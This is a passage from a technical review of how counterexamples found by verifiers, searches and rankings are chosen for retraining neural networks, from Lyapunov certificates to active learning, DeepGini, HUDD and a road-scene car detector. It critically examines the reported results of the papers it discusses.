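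Neural networks don't fit this approach well. The remaining values of a polynomial's coefficients form a convex region with a useful centre, but the neural network weights that satisfy the same conditions may lie in separate or oddly shaped regions.

Near-duplicate counterexamples shift even a central candidate. If a number θ must lie between 0 and 1, the sum ln θ + ln(1 − θ) is largest at θ = 0.5. With four copies of the constraint θ > 0, the sum becomes 4 ln θ + ln(1 − θ), which is largest at θ = 0.8. A cluster of similar samples thus pushes the candidate further from the violation they represent, which increases its margin there but may bring it closer to violating another condition.

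### Keeping only the corner points

Masti, Fabiani and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-example guided inductive synthesis of control Lyapunov functions for uncertain systems*, discard samples that add nothing to the constraints. They study systems of the form

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k),

where u is the control input and the matrices A and B may take any values in a known set. One controller and one function V have to work for all of them. A counterexample here is a pair of matrices for which the current V and controller fail, rather than a state. Nor is there a neural network to train, since V is quadratic and the control input is a linear function of the state.

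In each round, the learner keeps only the samples at the corners of their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The other samples are weighted averages of the corners. Once V and the controller are fixed, the test for stability requires a matrix that depends linearly on A and B to have no negative eigenvalues. If that holds at the corners, it also holds for every weighted average of them, so discarding the other samples doesn't change the result of the test.

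In one example, A has 16 uncertain entries, each with a lower and an upper limit. The standard method imposes a constraint for every combination of limits, and the resulting 65,536 constraints were too many for the computer that Masti and colleagues used. Their loop found a solution in a few tens of seconds from five samples, one initial sample and four counterexamples. They then checked every combination, and the solution worked for all of them. In a second example, with a spherical set of possible matrices, the loop ended after three rounds with four samples.

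Pruning probably contributes little to the saving in these examples. The verifier searches for the worst pair of matrices, which, apart from ties, lies at a corner of the permitted set. That point is also a corner of the convex hull of any samples that include it, so an exact search produces no counterexamples to discard. Pruning could remove the arbitrary starting sample, but five points in 16 dimensions are almost always all corners of their convex hull. Pruning would be more useful with the faster local search that Masti and colleagues also suggest, because that search can return less extreme counterexamples. They don't report results for the same loop without pruning.

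Pruning in this way would be unsafe for the states used to train a neural certificate, because the conditions on V are not linear in the state. In the simplified version of the example from Abate and colleagues, the states (90, 0.5), (90, 2) and (90, 40) lie on a straight line. Any positive c satisfies the condition at the first state, the last requires c above 197, and the middle one requires c above 2,025. Keeping only the two ends would discard the state that places the strictest requirement on c.

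### Keeping or dropping old counterexamples

Abate et al. and Hsieh et al. add new samples without removing old ones. The sample set stays manageable for the small networks of Abate et al., because their loop adds at most 42 points per round for at most 100 rounds, or 4,200 points in total. If old points were dropped, training could undo an earlier correction, and the loop might alternate between the same violations endlessly. A finished certificate would be no less reliable, because the verifier checks the whole region.

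Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in a different kind of training, for *SoundnessBench*. They build small classifiers with planted counterexamples to test whether verifiers wrongly report these classifiers as correct. The network has to misclassify a planted input but classify the inputs around it correctly, so that attacks don't reveal the error. The nearest correctly classified point that a search found was, on average, only 0.0003 from the planted input in one network and 0.0007 in another.

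Zhou and colleagues correct the surrounding inputs with adversarial training, which normally keeps no list of earlier alterations. They found that without such a list, training struggled to converge, because correcting the network on a new alteration often broke it on earlier ones. Their remedy is a sliding window. For each input, they keep the alterations from the last 300 passes and minimise

(1/|W|) Σ ℓ(net(x + δ), y), summed over every alteration δ in the window W.

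Once the window is full, each alteration has a weight of 1/300 and drops out after 300 passes. The network must therefore still resist recent alterations, but the list stays the same size for the rest of the 5,000 passes. With 20 inputs per network, a full window holds 6,000 altered inputs. For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR10, it would hold 15 million.

In 22 of Zhou and colleagues' 26 finished networks, strong attacks missed at least seven of the ten planted counterexamples and found no errors around the ordinary inputs, as intended. The training method also limits how strongly a network favours the wrong label at a planted input, so these results don't measure the benefit of the window alone. The tests also exposed false proofs by a 2023 version of Marabou, the verifier used in the docking experiments. Those errors didn't occur on fully connected networks with rectified linear units,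 the type that Mandal and colleagues used.

Certificate training needs a window less than the method of Zhou and colleagues does. They deliberately give the network conflicting aims at almost the same place, whereas a valid certificate satisfies every condition at once. New corrections can still disturb old ones, but with only a few thousand points, keeping the whole list is a simpler way to protect against this.

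## Picking distinct failures from many: exclusion zones, clusters and rankings

Abate and colleagues added random neighbours to each counterexample because their verifier returned so few. Often, though, a search finds thousands of failures, many of them almost the same, and training can use only some of them. One remedy is to prevent the search from returning the same failure again. Another is to collect the failures first, then choose among them by ranking or grouping them.

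### Blocking counterexamples already found

A verifier given the same query twice will usually return the same counterexample. *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (Spiegelman, Amir and Katz, 2025) avoids this by changing the query each time. The paper studies active learning, in which a network starts with a small labelled set and people label a few more images in each round. A counterexample close to a labelled image is given the same label, so it adds training data without extra labelling. For each newly labelled image, the search works as follows.

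1. The verifier Marabou looks for an altered image for which the network prefers its second choice to its original answer. No pixel may change by more than ε.
2. The next query excludes a small region around that counterexample. If the counterexample's first pixel is 0.5, for instance, the query can require a first pixel below 0.4999 or above 0.5001.
3. The queries continue until the verifier has found ten counterexamples or time runs out. If it finds none, ε increases slightly and the verifier tries again.

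An exclusion zone like the one in step 2 guarantees almost no variety. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one grey level, and the next counterexample could match the last one in every other pixel. A wider zone on a single pixel would also rule out very different images that have a similar value at that pixel. A zone covering all 784 pixels of a digit image would need 1,568 alternatives in the query, which would probably slow the verifier. The ten counterexamples also tend to produce the same wrong answer, because the queries cover only the network's second choice.

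Spiegelman and colleagues compared these counterexamples with examples from FGSM, an attack that moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. They made up to ten FGSM examples per image by varying the step size, so these examples all lie on one line through the original image. They tested on MNIST, CIFAR10 and fashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes. The networks had one hidden layer of 32 units, or 128 for CIFAR10. People would label 50 images in each of 20 rounds, or 1,000 per round for CIFAR10.

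The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average test accuracy over all rounds. BADGE selects images that would change the network strongly and in different ways, and DFAL selects images close to the decision boundary.

| Dataset | Images selected by | No added examples | With FGSM examples | With verifier examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BADGE | 82.5% | 87.1% | 87.4% |
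| MNIST | DFAL | 83.6% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| MNIST | Random choice | 80.8% | 85.2% | 84.1% |
| fashionMNIST | BADGE | 72.9% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| fashionMNIST | DFAL | 71.6% | 76.8% | 76.3% |
| fashionMNIST | Random choice | 72.0% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR10 | BADGE | 37.2% | 36.4% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR10 | DFAL | 36.6% | 36.6% | 37.7% |
| CIFAR10 | Random choice | 37.1% | 37.0% | 38.8% |

The verifier's examples did better than FGSM's in six of the nine comparisons, including all three on CIFAR10. Spiegelman and colleagues suspect that variety is the reason. They measured how far apart the examples lay in the network's last hidden layer, and the verifier's examples were more spread out in all nine comparisons. But more spread didn't always mean higher accuracy. With randomly chosen MNIST images, the average distance was 36.6 for the verifier's examples and 26.5 for FGSM's, yet FGSM's examples produced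 the better network.

The size of the changes may matter as much as their variety. With BADGE and random choice, the verifier began its search within 0.01 of each image, while FGSM moved every pixel by 0.05 to 0.1. On CIFAR10, such large changes hardly helped or even did harm, so a fairer test would limit both methods to the same ε. A stronger attack with random starting points, such as PGD, would also give more varied examples than FGSM and need far less computation than a verifier.

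DFAL normally adds one counterexample per image, so its runs give some idea of how much additional ones help. The first counterexample raised average accuracy by 2.0 points on MNIST, 3.7 on fashionMNIST and 1.0 on CIFAR10. Nine more from the verifier added only 1.3, 0.9 and 0.0 points. Part of that smaller gain may come from longer training, since ten passes through a larger training set involve more weight updates. All these figures are for ordinary test images, so they don't measure how well the networks resist counterexamples that weren't in the training set.

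### A filter for repeated errors

In *Teaching by Failure*, Vejendla (2025) discards near-copies after the search instead of blocking them beforehand. He retrains a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on problems it gets wrong. The tasks include adding whole numbers, sorting lists and checking whether brackets balance. In each of five rounds, a generator produces 50,000 problems and a program checks the network's answers. The problems it fails are added to the training set with their correct answers, and the network trains on old and new examples together.

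Before adding a failure, the method compares it with every example already in the set. It breaks each text into n-grams, which are short runs of adjacent symbols, and calculates the similarity of two texts as the number of distinct n-grams they share divided by the number of distinct n-grams that appear in either. If the new failure's similarity to any example exceeds a threshold such as 0.9, the method discards it.

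This filter catches repeated text better than repeated errors. Suppose the n-grams are pairs of adjacent characters. Then "123+456" and "123+457" share five of seven distinct pairs, a similarity of 0.71, so the filter keeps both. The sums 37+48 and 56+29 test the same skill, carrying a one from the last column, but share no pairs. The filter can also discard a useful example. The strings "()()" and "()()(" contain the same pairs, so their similarity is 1, but only the first is balanced.

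Vejendla doesn't test the method without the filter, but the variety probably comes mostly from searching again after each round of training. On the addition task, mistakes with a single carry fell from 65% of failures in the first round to 5% in the fourth. Mistakes with several carries were the most common kind in the second round (55%), and answers of the wrong length were the most common in the third (45%). As one kind of error was corrected, other kinds made up more of the remaining failures, without anyone sorting them.

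To measure how well the networks handled longer inputs, Vejendla used the area under the curve of accuracy against length, for lengths beyond the original training set:

| Training | Addition | Sorting | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Random new problems added | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Longer problems added in fixed stages | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Short problems only, with ALiBi | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
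| Failures added | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

ALiBi is a change to the network's design that helps it process longer inputs. The main claim, a thirtyfold improvement, comes from comparing 0.61 with 0.02 on addition. But the original training set contained numbers of at most three digits, and the generator produced longer ones in later rounds, up to 11 digits if the five rounds are numbered from zero. The retraining data therefore included some of the "unseen" lengths.

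The lead is still large over networks that also trained on new problems, which are the better comparison. However, one of those networks may have stopped training too early in the main results. Training on random new problems scores only 0.16 on sorting in the table above, but the training times show it reaching 0.25 after 16.5 hours, compared with 5.6 hours for training on failures. The evidence that training on failures is faster is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the final gap.

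No program can check the answers on the three text classification tasks, so Vejendla counted a long text as a failure if the network gave the correct label a probability below 0.5. In a manual check of 200 such texts, the network's answer was wrong in 178. Training on the failures gave better results on long texts than training on the original data alone, but worse results than ALiBi.

### Ranking by indecision

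A common way to choose from a large pool is to rank the inputs by how undecided the network is about them. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, use the score

ξ = 1 − Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to label i. For the probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 1 − (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.04) = 0.62. For 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, it is only 0.34. The score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from these probabilities will differ, and it is highest when all labels are equally likely.

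Feng and colleagues designed DeepGini for unlabelled inputs, where an undecided answer suggests a mistake, but their retraining experiment used only failures. They ran four attacks on eight image classifiers and split the resulting images in half. They ranked one half, added the top 10% to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the other half. DeepGini's ranking raised average accuracy on these unseen failures from 0% to 96%. Rules that favour inputs which activate more of the network's units raised it to between 83% and 85%. DeepGini beat the best of those rules by 3 to 17 percentage points, depending on the network.

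The retraining experiment has no purely random baseline, but some of the methods it compares with DeepGini choose almost arbitrarily. On one digit network, one such method reached the highest possible coverage with fewer than 100 inputs and then had no basis for ordering the thousands that remained. DeepGini's lead therefore probably reflects a real advantage over picking failures at random.

DeepGini tends to choose mild violations. A failure with probabilities of 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01 scores only 0.06 and goes to the bottom of the list, even though the network is almost certain of its wrong answer. In the aircraft repairs, by contrast, choosing the worst violations usually saved rounds. Those repairs added one counterexample at a time, while Feng and colleagues added hundreds or thousands at once and measured accuracy on other failures, so a mild violation may be a poor constraint on its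 own but still useful as one example among many.

Of the methods in this section, DeepGini has the most direct test on failures kept out of selection. But the held-out images come from the same four attacks as the training images, so the test can't show whether the correction carries over to failures found by a different search. Feng and colleagues also don't report how retraining affected accuracy on unaltered images.

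### A group for each pair of classes

Two nearly identical images usually get nearly identical scores, so they rank next to each other, and training gets both or neither. *Multiple-boundary clustering and prioritization to promote neural network retraining* (2021) describes a method, MCP, that is meant to prevent this. MCP first groups inputs by the decision boundary they lie near, such as the boundary between 4 and 9 in a digit classifier. It then ranks the inputs so that each boundary supplies an equal share. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so there can be up to 45 groups.

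Suppose a search finds 900 failures in which the network confuses 4 and 9, all with scores around 0.50, and ten failures for each of ten other pairs of digits, with scores around 0.45. If training can use 100 failures, ranking by score alone selects all 100 from the first group. Dividing the 100 equally among the 11 groups selects about nine from each, so training includes every kind of confusion the search found.

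Whether that is better depends on how many examples it takes to correct each boundary. If nine are enough to correct the confusion between 4 and 9, the ranking wastes 91 places. If it takes 50, the equal division may correct the rare confusions but leave most of the 900 common failures in place. With a budget of 150, the method could include all 100 rare failures and 50 of the common ones. Grouping should therefore help most when the budget is large enough to correct the biggest group and still include examples from the others.

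In experiments with three networks and 33 simulated testing conditions, retraining on MCP's selections produced significantly better networks than retraining on those of rival methods. But MCP's groups are coarse. It puts a slanted 4 and a 4 with a gap in its outline in the same group if both look like a 9, even though they may need different corrections.

### Grouping by what influenced the answer

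*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a method that divides failures more finely by using the network's internal activity. The assumption is that two failures with the same cause will depend on similar patterns of this activity.

1. For each test image that the network gets wrong, HUDD traces the output back through the layers and calculates how much each unit contributed. The result for one layer is a heatmap.
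2. It measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps and merges similar images into clusters. It does this for each layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.
3. It goes through a pool of new, unlabelled images and assigns each to the cluster that contains the most similar failure. If that cluster has reached its quota, the image goes to the next closest cluster with room.
4. People label the selected images. HUDD then copies images in the smaller clusters at random until every cluster is as large as the biggest one.
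5. The network trains on these images together with its original training data.

The quota for cluster i is

Uᵢ = |T| · s · (1 − a) · |Cᵢ| / |C|,

where |T| is the number of test images, a is the test accuracy, |Cᵢ| is the number of failures in the cluster, |C| is the total number of failures and s is 0.3. Because |T|(1 − a) is itself the number of failures, the formula reduces to 0.3·|Cᵢ|. A cluster of 200 failures gets 60 new images.

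The copying in step 4 changes the weights considerably. For a network that detects where a driver is looking, HUDD selected 1,615 images in 16 clusters, then copied images until each cluster had 262, for a total of 4,192. Each image in a cluster with only 26 selected images would count about ten times. HUDD duplicates images on purpose to give every cluster the same total weight, whereas duplicates in *SpecRepair* could accidentally give one kind of violation too much weight.

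Fahmy and colleagues tested HUDD on six networks against two baselines with the same number of labelled images. One baseline retrains on randomly chosen images. The other keeps only the images in a random sample that the network gets wrong. Both copy their images until they have as many as HUDD. The figures are test accuracies, and the retrained ones are based on ten repetitions:

| Task | Before | HUDD | Random images | Failures in a random sample |
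|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% | 95.77% |
| Closed eyes | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% | 91.65% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.30% | 66.73% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% | 72.02% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% | 92.63% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% | 96.63% |

HUDD raised accuracy by up to 30 points, but almost all of that gain came from having more labelled images. Its lead over the better baseline was between 0.3 and 2.1 points. Even that lead may be inflated, because HUDD formed its clusters from errors on the same test set that Fahmy and colleagues used to measure the result. The test images weren't used for training, but they influenced which images HUDD selected, which wasn't true of the baselines. A second test set would show how much of the lead remains on failures that weren't used for clustering.

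In five of the six tasks, training only on failures did slightly worse than training on all the random images. A likely reason is that the failures were repeated, which can give them more weight but doesn't add variety. For head pose, the random samples contained on average fewer than 13 failures, and each had to appear about 55 times to reach the required total.

### When clusters use up the budget

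HUDD's quotas depend on the assumption that the network fails on new images as often as on test images, and for the same reasons. This appears to be badly wrong for head pose, where the network failed on 56% of the test images but only about 2.6% of a random sample from the new pool. At that rate, the pool of 4,700 images contained about 124 failures, but HUDD selected 481 images. If the published counts are correct, the network already classified at least about 74% of them correctly. HUDD still did better than the baselines, so some of these images were probably useful neighbours of real failures, but people labelled many that needed no correction.

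Some clusters contain real failures that more examples can't correct. One gaze cluster shows eyes looking straight ahead. The network has eight possible answers, such as "top centre" and "bottom left", but none for the middle, so every answer it gives for these images is wrong. Another cluster contains closed eyes, which also have no correct label. Fahmy and colleagues say that engineers have to add a class in such cases, or improve the simulator if the images are unrealistic. But the automatic selection adds images to these clusters as it does to any other, and the copying step gives them as much weight as clusters that retraining could correct.

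Errors close to the border between two labels may be real but harmless. The label changes from "top right" to "top centre" at a gaze angle of 67.5 degrees, so a network that confuses 67 and 68 degrees gives the wrong label even though it is off by only one degree. Ranking images by indecision doesn't avoid this problem, because these images also score high. Someone can catch these errors by looking at a few images from each cluster before setting its quota. At five images per cluster, that would have meant inspecting about 80 of the 5,371 gaze failures. In HUDD, engineers inspect the clusters, but their findings don't affect the selection.

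The clusters seem meaningful enough for such a check. In the three simulated tasks where Fahmy and colleagues could test this, between 57% and 88% of the clusters had a measurable property, such as how wide the eye was open, that could plausibly explain the errors. Some of the other clusters had visible causes that the simulator's settings didn't capture, such as white teeth.

### Comparisons of selection rules

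Choosing retraining inputs by rank generally works better than choosing them at random. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) compared the two methods on MNIST and on TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft on the ground. It added 600 digits for MNIST and 400 taxiway images for TaxiNet, only 1% of the original training data in each case. Ranked inputs improved accuracy more than random ones in most cases, but the advantage was much clearer for some networks than for others, and the experiment didn't establish why.

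More recent studies have moved towards combining ranking with variety. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) argue in *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs* that ranking by uncertainty selects many similar images near the decision boundary, while selecting only for variety brings in images that the network already gets right. They compared their own rule with six others on three image classifiers, including one for ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They repeated each retraining run five times, and the experiments took about 61 days.

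Their rule first selects the images for which the network's two highest probabilities are closest together. It then chooses the others to make the set more varied. To measure variety, it assigns each image ten concepts, such as objects that appear in it, and calculates

−Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

where p_c is the share of concept c among all the concepts in the set. To simplify, suppose that each image has only one concept. Four pictures of dogs then score 0. Two dogs, a cat and a car score 1.5, and four different objects score 2.

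This combination improved the retrained networks more than any of the six alternatives, for every network and budget. On ImageNet, it averaged 38% on their measure of accuracy improvement, 5.7 points above the next best. The best results came from filling only 5% to 20% of the budget by uncertainty. A rival method, SETS, first narrows the pool to the most uncertain images, keeping three times as many as it needs, and looks for variety only among those. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found that this saved time but gave worse results, probably because the discarded images included useful ones. They designed the winning rule themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

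*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) supports the view that the budget matters. It recommends selecting varied inputs for retraining when the budget is large, because a diversity measure rose sharply in the rankings as the number of inputs increased. For finding as many errors as possible in a classifier, the best choice at any budget was the inputs that differed most from what the network had learned, so the rule that finds the most failures is not necessarily the best one for correcting them.

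*Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) gives another reason to count the kinds of failure found as well as the total. It measured how quickly different rankings uncovered new types of error. Two rankings that prioritize inputs unlike the training data found the widest variety, ahead of the paper's own method. The comparison didn't test whether this wider variety led to better retraining.

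These comparisons mostly concern unlabelled images, whereas a repair loop's search has already confirmed that every candidate is a failure. In an unlabelled pool, the main weakness of selecting for variety is that it can pick inputs the network gets right, which can't happen in a repair loop. Uncertainty is less useful in a repair loop because no one has to guess which inputs will fail, although DeepGini's results suggest that it can still help to choose among known failures. A sensible rule for a repair loop would be to group the counterexamples, leave out groups that retraining can't correct, and rank only within the groups that remain. None of these studies tests that rule on counterexamples from a verifier.

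Choosing fewer examples can also make a repair faster. Some methods calculate new weights that satisfy a constraint for every example, so each near-copy lengthens the calculation while adding little information. *Accelerating constraint-based neural network repairs by example prioritization and selection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that ranking and selecting the examples beforehand speeds up this kind of repair.

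## Spread-out against concentrated counterexamples in a road-scene object detector

Ranking and clustering can only choose among failures that a search has already found, so where the search looks also matters. It can cover the possible inputs evenly or concentrate on areas where the network has failed before. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) compared both approaches on squeezeDet, a network that detects cars in road scenes. They concluded that evenly spread counterexamples tend to make the best training data. In their results, concentrated counterexamples did worse, but evenly spread and purely random ones hardly differed.

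### A generator with 14 parameters

The generator pastes pictures of one to three cars onto a picture of a road. Four of its parameters select the background and the car models from a library of 35 backgrounds and 36 cars. The other ten set each car's position across and along the road and the image's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. Nobody has to label the images, because the generator sets the cars' positions.

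SqueezeDet draws a box around each car it detects. A box is correct if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of cars that it finds. A scene is a counterexample if either figure is below 0.75. In a scene with at most three cars, missing one car always produces a counterexample. One false box does too, unless the network finds all three cars, because precision is then exactly 0.75.

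Dreossi and colleagues trained the network on 1,500 random scenes. On 750 other random scenes, it had a precision of 98.47% and a recall of 98.43%.

### Four ways to search

Uniform random sampling is equally likely to pick any combination of parameters. By chance, some areas of the parameter space get several samples and others get none.

A Halton sequence fills the gaps systematically. For one parameter between 0 and 1, it runs 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8, 7/8. A second parameter follows the same pattern in thirds and ninths (1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9, 7/9), and each further parameter uses the next prime number. With 14 parameters, the last two use 41 and 43. In the standard version, their values rise almost in step for the first 40 scenes, so even coverage takes many samples.

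Cross-entropy sampling starts with a broad probability distribution over parameter values and repeatedly shifts it towards the values that produced failures. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that splits each parameter's range into equal intervals. With four brightness intervals, each would start with a probability of 25%. If 60% of the failures came from the darkest interval, its probability would rise towards 60%.

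The last method samples at random but requires the counterexamples to be at least 0.5 apart. For two scenes m and m′, the distance is

d(m, m′) = D + √(Σ (mₖ − m′ₖ)²),

where D is the number of differences in background and car models, and the sum covers the ten numerical parameters. In one example, two scenes have the same background and cars, but one car moves from (0.50, 0.41) to (0.20, 0.80). The distance is √(0.30² + 0.39²) = 0.49, just under the limit. (The paper gives 0.48, presumably from unrounded positions.) Another scene differs from the first only in its background and one car model, so its distance from the first is 2.

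A new background or car model adds a full point, so the limit affects only scenes that have the same background and car models. There are 1,260 combinations of one car and a background, and more than 1.6 million of three cars and a background. The rule should therefore reject few random scenes and give results close to those of plain random sampling.

### Results on each kind of failure

With each search method, Dreossi and colleagues collected 1,500 counterexamples to the original network. They added half to the training set and kept the other half for testing. A fifth test set mixed failures from all four methods. For comparison, they also tried ordinary augmentation, which crops, flips and blurs existing training images. The table gives precision and recall in per cent, averaged over five experiments:

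| Added to training | Random failures | Halton failures | Cross-entropy failures | Minimum-distance failures | Mixed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.7 / 74.3 | 62.8 / 75.6 | 37.2 / 48.7 | 74.3 / 83.7 | 64.1 / 76.3 |
| Ordinary augmentation | 69.1 / 80.8 | 68.2 / 79.9 | 39.2 / 51.2 | 78.2 / 87.7 | 69.9 / 81.4 |
| Random | 76.3 / 86.7 | 75.2 / 86.7 | 58.9 / 72.4 | 84.8 / 97.5 | 77.0 / 88.2 |
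| Halton | 79.2 / 86.7 | 78.4 / 87.3 | 56.4 / 66.9 | 86.5 / 96.0 | 79.8 / 88.3 |
| Cross-entropy | 77.8 / 78.0 | 76.3 / 77.2 | 61.4 / 70.1 | 86.7 / 85.4 | 78.4 / 78.7 |
| Minimum distance | 75.2 / 86.4 | 75.6 / 87.2 | 60.6 / 72.0 | 86.8 / 96.1 | 76.7 / 88.2 |

These are the average gains over the original network across the five test sets, as published, with the search time per counterexample:

| Added to training | Precision gain (points) | Recall gain (points) | Search time (seconds) |
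|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 4.91 | 4.46 | none |
| Random | 14.43 | 14.56 | 30 |
| Halton | 16.05 | 14.57 | 92 |
| Cross-entropy | 16.11 | 6.18 | not given |
| Minimum distance | 14.95 | 14.26 | 55 |

The recall gain reported for Halton appears to be a mistake. The full results give 13.32 points for Halton and 14.57 for random sampling, so the random sampling figure may have been entered for both methods. With the corrected figure, Halton gained 1.6 points more precision than random sampling but 1.3 points less recall. The average of the precision and recall gains is 14.7 points for Halton, 14.6 for minimum distance and 14.5 for random sampling. Halton's search took three times as long as random sampling and produced essentially the same result.

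Cross-entropy sampling, the exception, gained as much precision as Halton but less than half as much recall. On random failures, the network trained on its counterexamples found 78.0% of the cars, compared with 86.7% for the network trained on random ones. For a self-driving car, missing another vehicle is usually more dangerous than a false detection. The cross-entropy network may have learned to report fewer boxes, which would remove false detections but also miss real cars. A different confidence threshold might recover some of the recall, but the paper reports only one precision and one recall for each test.

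Concentrating the search did find harder scenes. The original network detected fewer than half of the cars in the cross-entropy failures. Of the four networks trained on counterexamples, the one trained on Halton samples had the lowest precision and recall on these scenes. The mixed test set probably contains few cross-entropy failures, so they carry little weight in the averages. The original network's precision on the mixed set is 64.1%, but an equal mix of the four test sets should give 59.0%.

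Retraining on the counterexamples from each search method improved results on failures found by the other three, as in the rendering experiment by Jain and colleagues. Some of this improvement would probably occur without counterexamples. The original network got all of these test scenes wrong, so a network trained on the same 1,500 images from a different starting point would probably get some of them right. Dreossi and colleagues don't report such a control. They also don't compare the counterexamples with 750 new random scenes, most of which the network would already handle correctly, so the lead over ordinary augmentation combines the benefit of new scenes with the benefit of choosing failures.

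### Does variety explain the Halton result?

Dreossi and colleagues attribute Halton's performance to the greater diversity of its samples, from which the network can learn new features. However, they don't report how far apart each method's counterexamples were, even though they defined a distance to measure this.

The lead in precision could also be due to chance. The paper gives averages of five experiments but not how much the results varied. *Scenic* (2018), which introduces a programming language for describing such scenes, gives a rough idea of the variation. It reports a precision of 72.9 ± 3.7% on ordinary scenes over eight training runs of the same detector on other simulated images. If 3.7 points is the standard deviation and the runs of Dreossi and colleagues varied as much, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is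 larger than Halton's 1.6-point lead over random sampling. Halton had higher precision on four of the five test sets, but that is weak confirmation because the same trained networks produced all five results.

The Halton and random searches also probably didn't sample the same mix of scenes. Both should sample each region in proportion to its size, so over many samples they should find failures at about the same rate. But in a separate test of 10,000 samples, Halton found 287 failures and random sampling found 103, and chance would rarely move the random count by more than about 20. One method may, for instance, have generated more scenes with several cars. Any advantage of the Halton counterexamples could come from such a difference instead of their even spread.

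These counts are also hard to reconcile with the search times. Random sampling needed about 97 scenes per failure and Halton about 35. Halton points take almost no time to compute, so Halton should have been faster, but its reported time per counterexample was three times that of random sampling.

*Scenic* has better evidence for variety, although it also used simulated images. The detector had mistaken one car for three, and the researchers traced the error partly to the car being close to the camera and at a slight angle. They then replaced 400 of the 4,000 training images, so the training set stayed the same size:

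| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Altered copies of the misclassified image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Close cars at any angle | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

Precision was highest with the broadest set and fell with copies of a single failure. Recall fell slightly in every case. *Scenic* suggests that the narrower sets caused overfitting. The replacement images didn't all have to be failures, so the experiment mainly shows how broadly to generalise from one counterexample.

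Variety doesn't always help once the examples are hard enough. For models that reason about text and images, *Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026) found no benefit from adding rules for variety when examples were already selected by difficulty. On one dataset, selecting by difficulty alone gave a score of 46.4, and excluding some topics as well lowered it to 44.4. Those models and data are very different from a car detector's, but the result is a reason to test variety separately from difficulty.

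Dreossi and colleagues used the same generator for their training and test scenes to keep differences between data sources from affecting the comparison, and they left photographs for future work. The results therefore show whether a correction carries over to other arrangements of the same 36 cars on the same 35 backgrounds, but not which search method best prepares the detector for a new road or for an obstacle that the generator can't produce. Real images also differ from generated ones in subtler ways. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) describes a method that reduces this gap by randomly changing the strength of coarse and fine patterns in synthetic images.

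### A search between the two extremes

A search doesn't have to choose permanently between even coverage and concentration. Viswanadha and colleagues split each parameter's range into intervals, as in their cross-entropy sampler, but also favour intervals that the search has rarely tried. Each interval gets the score

failure rate + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the total number of samples so far and n is the number from that interval. For each parameter, the search samples next from the interval with the highest score. Suppose that after 100 samples, one interval has failed in 40% of 50 tries and another in 20% of five tries. Their scores are 0.83 and 1.56, so the search returns to the less explored interval despite its lower failure rate.

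They tested this rule on simulated driving, where a failure meant coming within five metres of another vehicle. In 30-minute searches of seven situations, it found more failures than Halton sampling and slightly fewer than cross-entropy sampling. Plots of the sampled points suggest that it also covered the space more widely than cross-entropy sampling. Running five simulators in parallel produced 2.7 to 5.0 times as many samples in the same time. They didn't retrain a network on the failures.

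### How many counterexamples to add

Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the whole loop, using only random sampling. In each round, they tried adding counterexamples equal to 8%, 17%, 35% or 50% of the original training images. They kept the most accurate network and searched for new failures of that network. This table gives precision and recall in per cent for the original network and the best one from each round:

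| Network | Share added | Original test scenes | First-round failures | Second-round failures | Third-round failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 98.5 / 98.4 | 69.6 / 79.8 | – | – |
| After round 1 | 17% | 98.8 / 99.1 | 82.0 / 92.2 | 59.2 / 84.1 | – |
| After round 2 | 50% | 99.0 / 99.4 | 86.5 / 93.4 | 82.2 / 91.9 | 53.1 / 70.2 |
| After round 3 | 17% | 99.7 / 99.7 | 83.8 / 91.2 | 81.0 / 90.4 | 87.9 / 94.7 |

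The first figures in each failure column are low because the search selected scenes on which that network failed. Later networks did much better on those scenes, including the held-back failures from earlier rounds.

No share of added counterexamples was best in every round. In the first round, adding more helped only up to a point: adding 8% raised precision on held-back failures by 6.7 points, 17% by 12.4, 35% by 12.7, and 50% by 10.4. Adding 50% was clearly best in the second round, and 17% was best in the third.

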